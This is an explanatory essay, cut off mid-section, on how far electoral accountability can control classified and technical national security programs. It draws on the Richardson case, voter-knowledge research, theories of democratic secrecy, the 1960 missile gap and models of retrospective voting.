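# How far elections control secret and technical national security programs

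## What it means for elections to control a secret program

Electoral accountability is the control voters have over officials through their power to re-elect them or vote them out. Democracies rely on it for schools, taxes and roads, where voters can see at least some of what the government does. They also rely on it for weapons, surveillance and covert operations, which most voters never see and few could judge if they did. Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists have long disputed how much control elections give voters over such hidden programs. The same question would arise for a state-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

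American courts had to take a position on the question in the 1970s. The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money, and in 1967 a taxpayer named Richardson wrote to the Government Printing Office to ask for it. The Treasury sent him its general reports of receipts and spending. But Richardson had noticed that a 1949 statute lets the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) account for its money "solely on the certificate of the Director", and he wrote back to ask whether this cast doubt on the Treasury's figures. The Treasury replied that it had nothing more to give him. He then asked it to seek the Attorney General's opinion, and when it declined, he sued.

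In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Richardson lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case, to challenge the CIA's secret accounts. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury of his own, and Richardson shared his with every member of the public. The Court therefore did not decide whether secret accounts are constitutional. Part of the injury he claimed was that, without details of CIA spending, he could not follow what Congress and the president were doing or vote properly on candidates for national office. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion pointed him to elections as the remedy. Burger wrote that people might think the electoral process "slow, cumbersome, and unresponsive", but citizens who convince enough of their fellow voters can change the people in charge. Courts still follow the decision; Go Syfert's *United States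 v. Richardson*, an index of later citations, lists a federal court relying on it in 2025.

The Court's answer to Richardson was circular, because he had said he could not vote properly without the accounts and it told him to get them by voting. Justice William O. Douglas made this objection in dissent, writing that the public cannot use the vote intelligently without a basic knowledge of where the money goes. He also wrote that voters could already remove legislators for any reason, so a duty to publish adds nothing if only voters can enforce it.

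The majority's answer is less circular than it appears, because voters can object to a rule of secrecy without knowing what it hides. Richardson knew that the CIA's accounts were secret, as did anyone else who had read the 1949 act. Burger also noted in his opinion that Congress can demand any accounting it wants and withhold money until it gets one. Elections can therefore serve as a remedy for the secrecy rule. It is much less clear that they can control what the CIA does with the money, which depends on the steps between a vote and a decision about a program.

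### From the voter to the program

Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls an agent accountable to a principal if it is understood that the agent must act on the principal's behalf and the principal can reward or punish the agent for their performance. Voters are the principals in an election, and they can reward or punish an official only by keeping or removing them.

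Elections can improve government in two ways. Under sanctioning, the threat of removal gives incumbents a reason to behave. Under selection, the vote itself picks better officials. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole write that accountability lets the public "screen and discipline" its officials, though they warn that it may also lead officials to pander to public opinion. The difference matters for secret programs because sanctioning needs some chance that voters will find out what an official did, while selection can work a little even if they never do. A voter who has never heard of a program can still pick the presidential candidate who seems more careful, and hope that the care extends to things she will never see. Theorists have not settled which effect is larger. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) find in their model that selection dominates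 where conditions do not favor incentives.

Either way, voters hold this power over very few people. In the United States, they choose a president, a vice president and the members of Congress. Congress approves the funding, and the president appoints agency heads. The agency heads direct program managers, who direct the engineers, analysts and contractors who do the work. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's parliamentary version of this chain: a civil servant answers to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to their constituents.

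Information has to travel up this chain and instructions back down. If a manager plays down a failed test, or an agency head avoids asking about it, everyone above them is left uninformed. Ordinary government has this problem too, and nobody expects voters to follow every meeting. Bruno argues that nearly all kinds of representative may plan and talk in private, provided they promptly disclose what they finally decide. In a classified program, the final decision usually stays secret as well. Legislative oversight committees are supposed to partly make up for this, but their members see information they cannot share with voters. For example, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*, on the intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026, has a classified annex.

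### What sets these programs apart

A specialized national security program is a government defense or intelligence program that is largely classified and takes technical knowledge to judge. Officials classify information to restrict who may read it. In the United States they mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm they expect its release to do to national security. A reader needs a clearance at that level and must need the information for work. For the most sensitive programs, officials also keep a separate list of the people who have access.

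Secrecy is a simpler problem than technical difficulty, because a leak or an order to declassify can end secrecy without making a program easier to understand. If the Pentagon published the complete design of a missile interceptor, most voters would still have to rely on experts to judge whether it could hit its target, and many of those experts work for the program or used to.

Two other features of these programs weaken electoral control further. The programs often outlive the officials who start them, so a president may face voters over a decision that someone else made ten years earlier. Few people know enough to object, so an objection usually has to start with an insider, whose clearance and career depend on the program's managers.

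### Four things people call control

Electoral control can mean that voters give a mandate in advance, as when a candidate promises to build or cancel a program, wins, and does it. This is the clearest case of steering, which means changing a program's decisions before or while officials make them. Such a mandate is very hard to get for a classified program, because candidates may not know the program exists, and those who do usually have a duty not to mention it.

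Others mean that voters remove officials for results that have already happened, whether or not the program then changes. Removing them may not improve the results. Democratic Audit's *Economic performance does not necessarily improve when under-performing governments are ejected* (2014) describes a study that compared unemployment across countries and over time and found little sign that the economy improves after voters throw a government out. In Britain, Labour lost ninety seats and power in 2010, and the number of unemployed stayed at or above its 2010 level in three of the next four years. Ministers control a weapons program far more directly than the labor market, so the finding is only a warning about such programs. Still, unemployment is highly visible and every challenger promises to reduce it, whereas voters who punish a government over a secret program cannot readily see its results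 or count on a challenger promising to change them.

A change of course after a change of government is a separate event, and it doesn't require voters to know about the program. New officials find out what exists and stop it or alter it. Some of the Constitution's early defenders put their hope in this. Douglas's dissent quotes Livingston, who argued in New York's ratification debate that corrupt schemes need a long series of steps, and that the constant turnover of members would defeat them "even if the people are unapprized of them". But Livingston was thinking of an assembly whose own members would have to carry out the scheme. A modern program has staff who stay on through elections, and new officials learn from them what there is to stop.

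The remaining effect is anticipation, in which officials change course now because they expect voters to object later. It may well be the most important of these effects, and it is the only one that outsiders cannot see. They can see mandates in campaign speeches, punishment in election results, and a new government's change of course in canceled contracts. But an official who drops a plan for fear of the voters looks the same from outside as one who dropped it because it cost too much, or one who never thought of it. Historians can sometimes use memos and minutes to tell these cases apart, often decades later. Until then, a public record with no sign that elections affected a program is only weak evidence that they had no effect, and it does not justify assuming that officials feared the voters.

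The threat of punishment at the polls weakens as exposure becomes less likely. An official who sees a one in twenty chance of a leak before the next election has little to fear, and may respond to the remaining risk by tightening secrecy rather than dropping the plan.

### Six conditions

An election can control a program only if six conditions hold at once. The table applies them to an invented case in which a government is secretly building a weapon to put into orbit and faces an election in November.

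| Condition | What must hold | In the invented case | Which kind of control needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Voters learn of the decision | A newspaper reports in June that the weapon exists | Punishing and steering |
| Attribution | Voters know who made it | Documents show that the sitting president ordered it | Punishing and steering |
| Weight | Voters care enough for it to change their vote | Some people who like the president's tax policy switch sides over the weapon | Punishing and steering |
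| Alternative | A candidate offers something else | The challenger promises to cancel it | Steering only |
| Timing | The vote comes before the decision is irreversible | The agency plans to launch the following spring | Steering only |
| Control | The winner can change the program | The new president orders a halt, and the agency and its contractors obey | Steering only |

The condition of weight is what political scientists call salience, or how much an issue affects voters' choice between candidates. A large majority can dislike a program and still have no effect on it if nearly all of them vote based on the economy.

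Punishment requires only the conditions in the top three rows and a rival on the ballot, who may share the president's view of the weapon or have no view at all. It also requires less visibility, because voters can punish a president for the result after the launch, or after the weapon falls out of the sky, without ever learning how the decision was made. The official must be running for office, however. An American president in a second term is not, so the punishment falls on the party's next candidate, if on anyone.

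Steering requires all six conditions to hold, so it is much harder than it looks when each condition is considered alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition had an independent 70 percent chance of holding. The three that punishment needs would hold together about 34 percent of the time, and all six about 12 percent. In reality the chances are not independent. A scandal that makes a program visible also gives it weight and gives a challenger a reason to take a stand, so the gap between punishment and steering could be narrower. But long secrecy tends to hurt both visibility and timing, because the weapon may already be in orbit by the time voters hear of it.

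Maloy (2015), in *Intermediate Conditions of Democratic Accountability*, draws a partly similar list of four conditions from research on elections in general: good information for voters, incentives that make politicians care about their electoral fate before the election, procedures that guarantee real alternatives, and shared norms about what deserves punishment. Information covers visibility and much of attribution; Maloy notes that complex policies and complex institutions both make it hard for voters to assign responsibility. Shared norms are similar to weight, since voters who judge a government by different standards cannot send it a coherent message. Anticipation depends on incentives, because an official who does not mind losing has no reason to anticipate the voters' judgment.

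Maloy's four do not include timing or control, probably because Maloy asks whether voters can effectively sanction politicians, which is a different question. A sanction can be effective against a president without affecting the program.

### The dilemma of democratic secrecy

Better journalism and better-informed voters would help with most of these conditions, but they cannot remove a difficulty with visibility that the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Democratic governments need the consent of the governed, and people cannot consent to what they do not know. Yet some policies work only as long as they stay secret. For those policies, in Thompson's words, quoted in Chinen's *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009), "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Chinen's example is the group that broke Japan's diplomatic codes before the attack on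 Pearl Harbor. Publishing what the messages contained would have given Americans a truer picture of the danger, but it would also have led Japan to change its codes, and the government in Washington would have lost that information too.

Thompson's solution was for citizens to decide openly what kinds of things officials may keep secret and on what terms, while the secrets themselves stay secret. Mokrosinska (2018) strengthens this proposal in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, arguing that people accept many laws they think mistaken because they accept the authority of the process that made them. If that authority does not depend on the content of each decision, it does not depend on citizens knowing the content. On this view, citizens can authorize the rules and limits of secrecy without knowing the details.

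Mokrosinska adds the condition that citizens must have some way to check that officials stay within the limits. This condition is the weakest part of the argument in practice. Mokrosinska quotes the political scientists Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes, who find representation odd because the agents decide what their principals will know about them. Citizens' consent to the rules is therefore only about as meaningful as their ability to check that officials follow them. Officials cannot make up for weak checks by claiming necessity, because, as Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, necessity alone does not make executive secrecy legitimate. Chinen also doubts that secrecy is always as necessary as officials claim, since a source is only worth protecting if its intelligence matters to policy, and often it matters only modestly.

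Even if Mokrosinska is right, the argument only settles whether a secret program can be legitimate. It does not give voters control over the program, because they can agree that the government may keep weapons research secret without deciding anything about the weapon in orbit.

The intelligence budget, Richardson's own subject, gives some idea of how much voting on the rules can achieve. Before 2007 no law required the government to publish even the total, according to *IC Budget*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 recommended declassifying the budget, and Congress enacted a version of that in 2007, months after an election changed the majority in both houses. The ballot therefore probably helped, thirty-three years after Burger pointed Richardson to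 it, although few people can have voted with the intelligence budget in mind. The law produced only one number. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) puts the request for the larger of the two intelligence budgets at $81.9 billion and rules out releasing any other classified figures from it.

The other budget pays for military intelligence, and the Pentagon publishes its total by choice. The Pentagon requested $33.6 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and $50.0 billion for 2027, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. Voters can therefore see that the request rose by $16.4 billion, or almost half, in one year, but what the extra money would buy is classified.

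## What voters know and care about when they vote

An election can control a secret program only if voters learn something about it and care enough to change their vote. Both are hard even for programs that aren't secret. *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) lists the share of federal spending that goes to defense among the facts that fewer than half of Americans could give. The military intelligence budget is much less well known, and few voters will ever look it up.

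### What surveys find

Much of this research goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 essay "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics". Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and Converse found that many people switched sides between interviews in no particular direction. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers fit a model in which a small minority held a firm opinion and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. If a pollster asks whether the government should build a new kind of warhead, most people will pick an answer, but many may be choosing at random, so the results may mislead politicians about what voters want.

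For their 1996 book *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, Delli Carpini and Keeter collected more than 2,000 factual questions that pollsters had asked over about fifty years. Only four in ten of the questions drew correct answers from more than half of respondents, and one in four drew them from fewer than a quarter. The average score on a fifty-question quiz was about 50 percent. The best-informed 30 percent got more than seven in ten right, while the worst-informed 30 percent got about one in four. Knowledge had hardly changed in half a century, even though Americans had far more schooling. Delli Carpini concludes that the average American is poorly informed but not uninformed, which seems fair, since majorities knew what a veto is and where presidential candidates stood on some major issues.

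Scores on foreign affairs are about as low. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Know About International Affairs?* (2022) gives a mean of 6.3 right answers to 12 multiple-choice questions, some of them presumably guesses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Americans Lack Knowledge of International Issues Yet Consider Them Important* reports a Gallup survey in which only 6 percent of people got at least 80 percent of the questions right, although seven in ten called international issues relevant to their daily lives. A Cato Institute commentary cites a poll from April 2015, the month negotiators reached a preliminary nuclear agreement with Iran, in which 55 percent of Americans said they had not followed news of the deal closely. According to the same commentary, Americans have no idea how many nuclear weapons their country has, although the government has published the number in some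 years.

Intelligence agencies come closest to the programs at issue here. Slick, Nguyen and Busby, in *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, report on University of Texas polls run since 2017. In each poll, between 20 and 24 percent of people had no opinion of the agencies or said they knew too little to form one. In 2024 the pollsters asked which institution was primarily responsible for monitoring the agencies. The most common answer was the National Security Council, which the president chairs, at 28 percent, while 22 percent named Congress, 21 percent the agencies' own directors and 13 percent the courts. An earlier round that Busby described had much the same result, with 20 percent naming Congress and 21 percent the courts. Voters who do not know who was supposed to monitor an agency cannot blame anyone for failing to do it.

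All of these questions have public answers, so the scores overstate what voters would know about a program whose existence is classified.

### Why it can be rational not to know

Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters can have good reason to stay uninformed, because learning about politics takes time and a better-informed vote changes who governs only if it decides the election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance of casting a deciding vote as of a week before the 2008 presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for an Electoral College win by the chance that the state would be tied if it was. The average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest, at about 1 in 10 million, in New Mexico,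 Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

If the better candidate's victory would be worth $10,000 to a voter personally, and her vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, her vote is worth a sixtieth of a cent to her. That is too little to justify spending even a minute with the newspaper to decide how to vote.

Voting is worth much more to people who care about others. The Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* points out that a decisive vote affects 300 million people. If the better candidate would improve each of their lives by the equivalent of $100, the total benefit is $30 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of bringing that about is worth $500, which easily justifies a trip to the polls.

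But it does not justify much study of any one program. Suppose a voter needs 40 hours to understand how a missile interceptor works, and that understanding it has a one in fifty chance of changing her vote for the better. The expected gain to the country is $10, or 25 cents for each hour of study. In Colorado in 2008 it would have been $60, or $1.50 an hour. These figures are probably too high, since a voter who would switch over a single program is likely to have seen little difference between the candidates. And if the interceptor is classified, she will not be able to learn its design from 40 hours of reading. The calculation does not apply to people who follow weapons policy because they enjoy it.

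### Shortcuts and who can supply them

Voters may not need to study an issue at length. In *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), Samuel Popkin argued that people make sensible choices using simple cues, such as a candidate's party, endorsements, and public behavior. Arthur Lupia tested the idea in "Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias" (1994). He surveyed Los Angeles County voters as they left the polls in 1988, when California's ballot included five long, technical, and competing measures on insurance. Those who knew little about the measures' contents but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like those who knew the contents well.

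Lupia's result suggests that technical difficulty alone need not stop voters from judging a program. They could judge a missile interceptor by finding out which physicists trust it and who pays those physicists. But such cues must come from people who know the details and are free to speak. The insurers in Lupia's study met both conditions and spent heavily to publicize their position. In a classified program, the people with equivalent knowledge are officials, contractors and cleared scientists, who risk prosecution or the loss of their clearance if they talk. Outside experts can speak freely but have to guess at the design. Disputes among experts would normally alert voters that something is wrong, but in a classified program they either stay inside it or take place between people who lack the facts.

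In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that people can learn from a speaker whose interests differ from theirs if the speaker would be penalized for lying or someone can check the claim. Usually, neither condition holds when an agency head vouches for a secret program.

Party is the easiest cue for voters to use, and it sometimes works well. Delli Carpini reports that in 1956 and 1960 about 20 percent of Americans thought the Democrats were more liberal on federal aid to minorities and about as many thought the Republicans were, a reasonable reading of the parties at the time. The parties then publicly moved apart on the issue, and many people noticed without studying it. In 1964 and 1968, between 50 and 60 percent said the Democrats were more liberal.

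Voters tend to rate the intelligence agencies more highly when their own party holds the White House. In 2020, under Donald Trump, 79 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats told the Texas pollsters that the agencies were effective at helping the president develop sound foreign policy. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 85 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said so. The public can see almost nothing of this work, so people were probably rating the president, as Slick and colleagues suggest. If so, their answers would have shifted in the same way whether the agencies' work had improved or declined.

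### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended the electorate on different grounds, arguing that the mistakes of individuals may cancel out in a large group. Suppose a million people vote, and only 100,000 of them know anything about the candidates. If 60 percent of the informed voters choose the better candidate, they give her a lead of 20,000 votes. The other 900,000 toss coins, which typically gives one side or the other a lead of about 950, so the better candidate is almost certain to win.

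The result depends on the uninformed voters splitting about evenly. If a false official statement shifts them from an even split to 52 to 48 in favor of the worse candidate, they give him a lead of 36,000 and he wins. Many polls would miss a shift that small, and a larger electorate would not help, because the leads among informed and uninformed voters would grow in proportion. Secrecy makes such shared errors more likely because, when only a few officials have the facts, most of what the public believes about a program comes from the same few briefings, leaks and denials.

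Voters' errors do not fully cancel out, even in ordinary politics. In "Uninformed Votes" (1996), Larry Bartels compared how Americans voted in six presidential elections with how a statistical model predicted they would have voted if fully informed. Incumbents did about five percentage points better than the model predicted they would have with informed voters, a bias that weakens elections as a check on them. The estimate rests on the debatable assumption that uninformed people, if they knew more, would vote like informed people who match them on traits such as age, income and education.

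### Giving voters the facts

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a large test of giving voters more information, in which independent teams ran coordinated field experiments in developing countries. The teams planned seven trials and completed six, one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico and two in Uganda. In the two months before an election, they gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, text message or video about how the incumbent or the incumbent's party had performed. The information covered irregular municipal spending in Brazil and how active legislators had been in Benin. Most teams first asked voters what they already believed, so they could tell whether the information would be good or bad news for each person. The teams also registered their plan of analysis before seeing the data, which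 makes it hard to hide a disappointing result.

Across 24,007 observations, good news raised the incumbent's support by an estimated 0.62 percentage points. Bad news also raised it, by 0.36 points, although the teams had expected bad news to lower it. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The trials could reliably detect only effects on the vote of about five percentage points or more. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of bad news runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5, so a small effect remains possible, and a loss of two points would decide plenty of elections. But the information also did not, on average, change what voters thought of politicians' integrity or effort, which suggests that voters did not take it in. They had plenty to learn, since the correlation between their beliefs about a politician's record and the record itself was only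 0.05.

There were some exceptions. Three teams also presented the information to voters in public rather than privately. In their pooled results, good news had a large effect, though this came mostly from one study, and bad news still had no effect. One of the Ugandan trials changed votes for district councilors but not for district chairs. These findings suggest that it may matter whether voters know their neighbors have heard the same information.

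The trials do not show that exposing a secret program would fail to sway voters, because a flyer about a mayor's accounts is very different from a front-page scandal about a weapons program. But Dunning and colleagues gave voters advantages that they would not have in judging a secret program. The subjects were close to voters' own lives, the records came mostly from auditors or other outside assessors, and the flyers and messages compared the incumbent with other politicians. Nobody can give American voters a similar comparison for a covert program.

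### One vote for many issues

A voter who knows about a program and dislikes it may still vote for the president who runs it, because she has only one vote and the candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and health care. Suppose the program counts for 3 percent of her choice and everything else counts for 97 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, she prefers candidate A by 1 on the program and candidate B by 0.1 on everything else. A then scores 1 × 0.03 = 0.03 and B scores 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, so she votes for B.

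The program would decide her vote only if its weight rose to just over 9 percent, or if her preference for B on everything else fell to about 0.03, which would make her almost indifferent between the candidates. A program that most voters dislike can therefore survive repeated elections, because hardly any of them are close enough to indifference for it to change their vote. Giving the issue more weight would not necessarily fix this, since in at least one formal model greater salience leads to worse policy.

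How much voters seem to care about foreign policy depends on how the survey question is asked. In a September 2024 Pew survey, 62 percent of registered voters said foreign policy would be very important to their vote, against 81 percent for the economy, but they could call as many issues very important as they liked. The national exit poll that November asked voters which of five issues mattered most. About 4 percent chose foreign policy, while around a third chose the economy and another third the state of democracy. A single secret program is a small part of foreign policy, so the 3 percent in the example is probably too high for most voters.

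One reply is that averages hide the people who do care. Converse thought the public divided into "issue publics", groups that each follow one subject closely and ignore most others. Pew Research Center's knowledge survey fits this view, since people interested in foreign policy averaged 7.4 right answers out of 12 and the rest averaged 4.6. A small group that votes on one issue can influence a candidate more than a large majority that does not vote on it.

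A small group of voters who care strongly about a weapon may move a candidate away from the majority's position. Suppose 70 percent of voters oppose the weapon, but only 5 percent would change their vote over it, and four in five of those want to keep it because they work for the contractor or live near the plant. A candidate who promises to cancel the weapon loses 4 percent of the vote and gains 1 percent. Secrecy makes this imbalance worse because the people who know a secret program best mostly earn their living from it, and people who would oppose it cannot organize against something they have never heard of.

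The strongest evidence that voters use foreign policy in choosing candidates comes from John Aldrich and co-authors. In *Foreign Affairs and Issue Voting* (1989), Aldrich, John Sullivan and Eugene Borgida found that voters in 1980 and 1984 saw clear differences between the presidential candidates on foreign and defense policy, and that these issues affected their votes about as much as domestic ones did. *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection*, a 2006 review by Aldrich and four others, concluded that the public holds reasonably coherent views on foreign policy and these views affect elections. The exit poll therefore understates the effect, since someone who names the economy as the top issue may still count a weak defense policy against a candidate.

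But the candidates of 1980 and 1984 argued in public about how much to spend on defense and how to deal with the Soviet Union, so voters could choose between more and less spending, or between a tougher and a softer policy. None of this evidence shows them choosing between designs, safeguards or secret operations. Even a choice about spending can go wrong if the facts that should settle it are secret, as happened in 1960.

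### The missile gap of 1960

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket powerful enough to do this could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later, President Dwight Eisenhower received the Gaither Report, a secret and alarming review of American defenses that soon reached the newspapers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles wasn't so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

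American intelligence agencies were also guessing. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* traces their forecasts of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles. In late 1957 the CIA expected 100 by 1960, and the Air Force expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had lowered its forecast to 36 by the end of that year, while the Air Force's remained higher. The Soviet Union had two in place at the end of 1960. The United States had its first ready in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviets during the supposed gap.

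Part of the error arose because the forecasts for years gave the number of missiles the Soviets *could* build, which officials and journalists compared with the number the United States planned to build. It was January 1960 before Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets probably would do. Critics saw the lower numbers as a trick, and Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, accused the administration of manipulating intelligence to mislead the public. The Air Force had an interest in high estimates, since a large Soviet force was the best argument for a large American one. In a declassified Defense Department account, an insider recalls that Air Force intelligence claimed a very large number of Soviet launch sites were already working or under construction.

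Senator John F. Kennedy was talking about a "missile gap" by August 1958 and made it a theme of his presidential campaign. In October 1960, weeks before the vote, he predicted on television that the Soviets would soon lead in missiles, which he called "very decisive weapons of war".

The evidence against the missile gap was secret. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits the breakthroughs to two CIA programs, the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. U-2s had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. Eisenhower would not cite the photographs publicly because doing so would have revealed what the planes could see and that they violated Soviet airspace. The Soviets had tracked and protested the first flights, but American voters did not learn of the program until the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. The photographs remained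 secret even then.

Kennedy had more information about the missile gap than the voters did. Day's *Of myths and missiles* cites a letter showing that the CIA director, Allen Dulles, briefed him in detail in the middle of the campaign and covered the gap. This does not prove that Kennedy knew the gap was false, because the U-2 had not photographed everything, and the first successful Corona mission, in late August, reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it. Kennedy may have believed the higher estimates, or he may have kept using a slogan that was working. In either case, briefing him did not give the voters the secret information.

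Kennedy beat Vice President Richard Nixon by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million, a margin so small that the missile gap, or almost any other issue, could have decided the election. In February 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one it favored the United States. By September, a national intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at no more than 25 ICBMs. Kennedy later wondered on tape whether someone could "analyze this story of the missile gap", a remark quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

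The new administration sped up American missile programs anyway. Eisenhower had started most of them, so the election was at most one cause of the buildup. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's vice president and successor, told a gathering that satellite photographs had since shown that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

In 1960, all of the six conditions except visibility held. Voters knew which administration to blame, although Eisenhower could not run again and the blame fell on Nixon. The issue mattered to voters, Kennedy offered an alternative, the vote came while the missile force was still small, and the winner could change the program. But what voters had learned was false, which was worse than knowing nothing. Their mistakes could not cancel out, since nearly all of them came from the same inflated estimates and Soviet boasts. If the election did speed up the buildup,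 it pushed the program in the wrong direction.

### Sagar on secrecy and oversight

The political theorist Rahul Sagar has made the fullest argument that such failures are built into democratic government. In *Secrets and Leaks*, he starts from the widely shared view that state secrecy is justified when it protects national security and not when it conceals wrongdoing. An overseer needs the secret information to tell which it is doing, but the executive controls that information. Sagar disagrees with the many scholars who blame modern presidents for abandoning an early American commitment to openness. He notes that the founders withheld information and ran covert operations, and that the republican writers they read had recommended secrecy.

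In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review in the CIA's journal, Manosevitz calls the executive's control over information the central problem. Judges tend to defer to the executive because they cannot assess the harm disclosure would do, and members of Congress depend on the executive for what they know. Voters are in a weaker position than either. Challengers usually are too, because even if the government briefs them, its officials choose what to show. Voters then hear one candidate make an accusation and the other deny it, and they cannot check either claim.

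Sagar would reluctantly tolerate some leaks. *Secrets and Leaks* (Aftergood 2014) lists his conditions for a justified leak. The leak should reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. The leaker should also act openly, except in cases of gross wrongdoing. Sagar calls this "bitter medicine", because the public can never be sure which leaks to believe. In January 1960, for example, newspapers printed leaked intelligence about the missile gap that they had partly misunderstood, and the leaks spread the false numbers further.

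Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thinks Sagar gives up on official reform too early. Between 1996 and 2012, a panel inside the executive branch overturned agencies' classification decisions fully in 27 percent of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41 percent. In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released decades of nuclear secrets, and a 1992 law led to the release of millions of pages about Kennedy's assassination. These examples show that officials sometimes reverse secrecy. They do much less to help voters hold officials accountable, because O'Leary's disclosures and the assassination records came out long after the officials responsible had last faced voters.

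In *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*, Posner finds a role for elections in Sagar's account that resembles Burger's answer to Richardson. A president who expects voters to punish excessive secrecy has a reason to limit it. The public does seem open to less secrecy: in the 2024 Texas poll, 65 percent of Americans, including 67 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans, said the intelligence agencies could share more without becoming less effective. But people can tell a pollster this without giving up anything else they want. To punish a president for secrecy, voters would have to care about it more than whatever else divides the candidates. They would also have to know how much secrecy is too much, which is hard to judge without seeing what it protects.

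Posner doubts that voters can judge secret programs, and thinks they are left to discipline the executive through very broad judgments about the state of the nation, such as "have we been attacked recently?" Voters can answer that question without a security clearance, but the answer doesn't show whether the programs work. A country may also go years without an attack because its enemies are weak or because it has been lucky.

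## Judging governments by results

Posner's question about recent attacks is an example of retrospective voting, which means voting on how things went under the incumbent rather than on what the candidates promise. If retrospective voting works, voters don't have to understand missile interceptors or even know that a secret program exists. They only have to notice whether the country is safe, and officials who want to stay in office will have to get the details right.

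The political scientist V. O. Key made the best-known case for this view in *The Responsible Electorate* (1966). Key used polls from 1936 to 1960 to compare voters who switched parties between presidential elections with those who did not. The switchers mostly moved toward the party whose record and policies they preferred, and Key concluded that "voters are not fools". He also thought that judging governments by their results gives officials a reason to use their initiative when something unexpected happens between elections.

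Morris Fiorina developed the argument that voters judge governments by results in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981). Voters know what life has been like under the incumbent, which is better evidence than a campaign speech and takes almost no effort to collect. Downs's voter, who has little reason to study policy, can still judge a government this way. Fiorina treated even party loyalty as a running tally of such judgments.

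### How the threat of removal works

Economists have tried to work out how much control voters get from judging results. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, considered an official who profits from overspending because overpaid contractors return some of the money as campaign contributions or future jobs. The voters all want the same, lower level of spending and can see what the official spends. They set a limit and re-elect her only if she keeps to it. She can take as much as possible this term and lose office, or take less and get another term.

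Suppose a politician could take $1 million in a term on top of a $500,000 salary, and would earn $800,000 in the same time outside politics. In her last term she faces no further election and takes the full $1 million, so that term is worth $700,000 more to her than private life. If she values next term's money at 80 percent of money now, she will give up as much as $560,000 in the term before to stay in office. Voters can therefore limit her to taking $440,000 in that earlier term. If they set a lower limit, she takes the full $1 million and leaves.

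So voters have only partial control even when they can see everything. A higher salary strengthens their control, because the official has more to lose: if her pay rose by $200,000, voters could hold her to $280,000. Longer terms weaken it, because the reward for restraint comes later. In her last term, voters have no control. Barro suggested that parties might help by offering later appointments to officials who behave well to the end. Otherwise, the problem can spread to earlier terms, as Ferejohn (1986) points out in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Voters would not re-elect an official for a term in which they could not control her, so she would have nothing to gain from restraint in the term before.

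Ferejohn's own model fits secret programs more closely, because its voters see only results. The official first learns how favorable conditions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then chooses how hard to work. The result is her effort multiplied by the conditions, and voters re-elect her if it reaches a target they have set. They cannot tell whether a result came from low effort in good conditions or high effort in bad ones.

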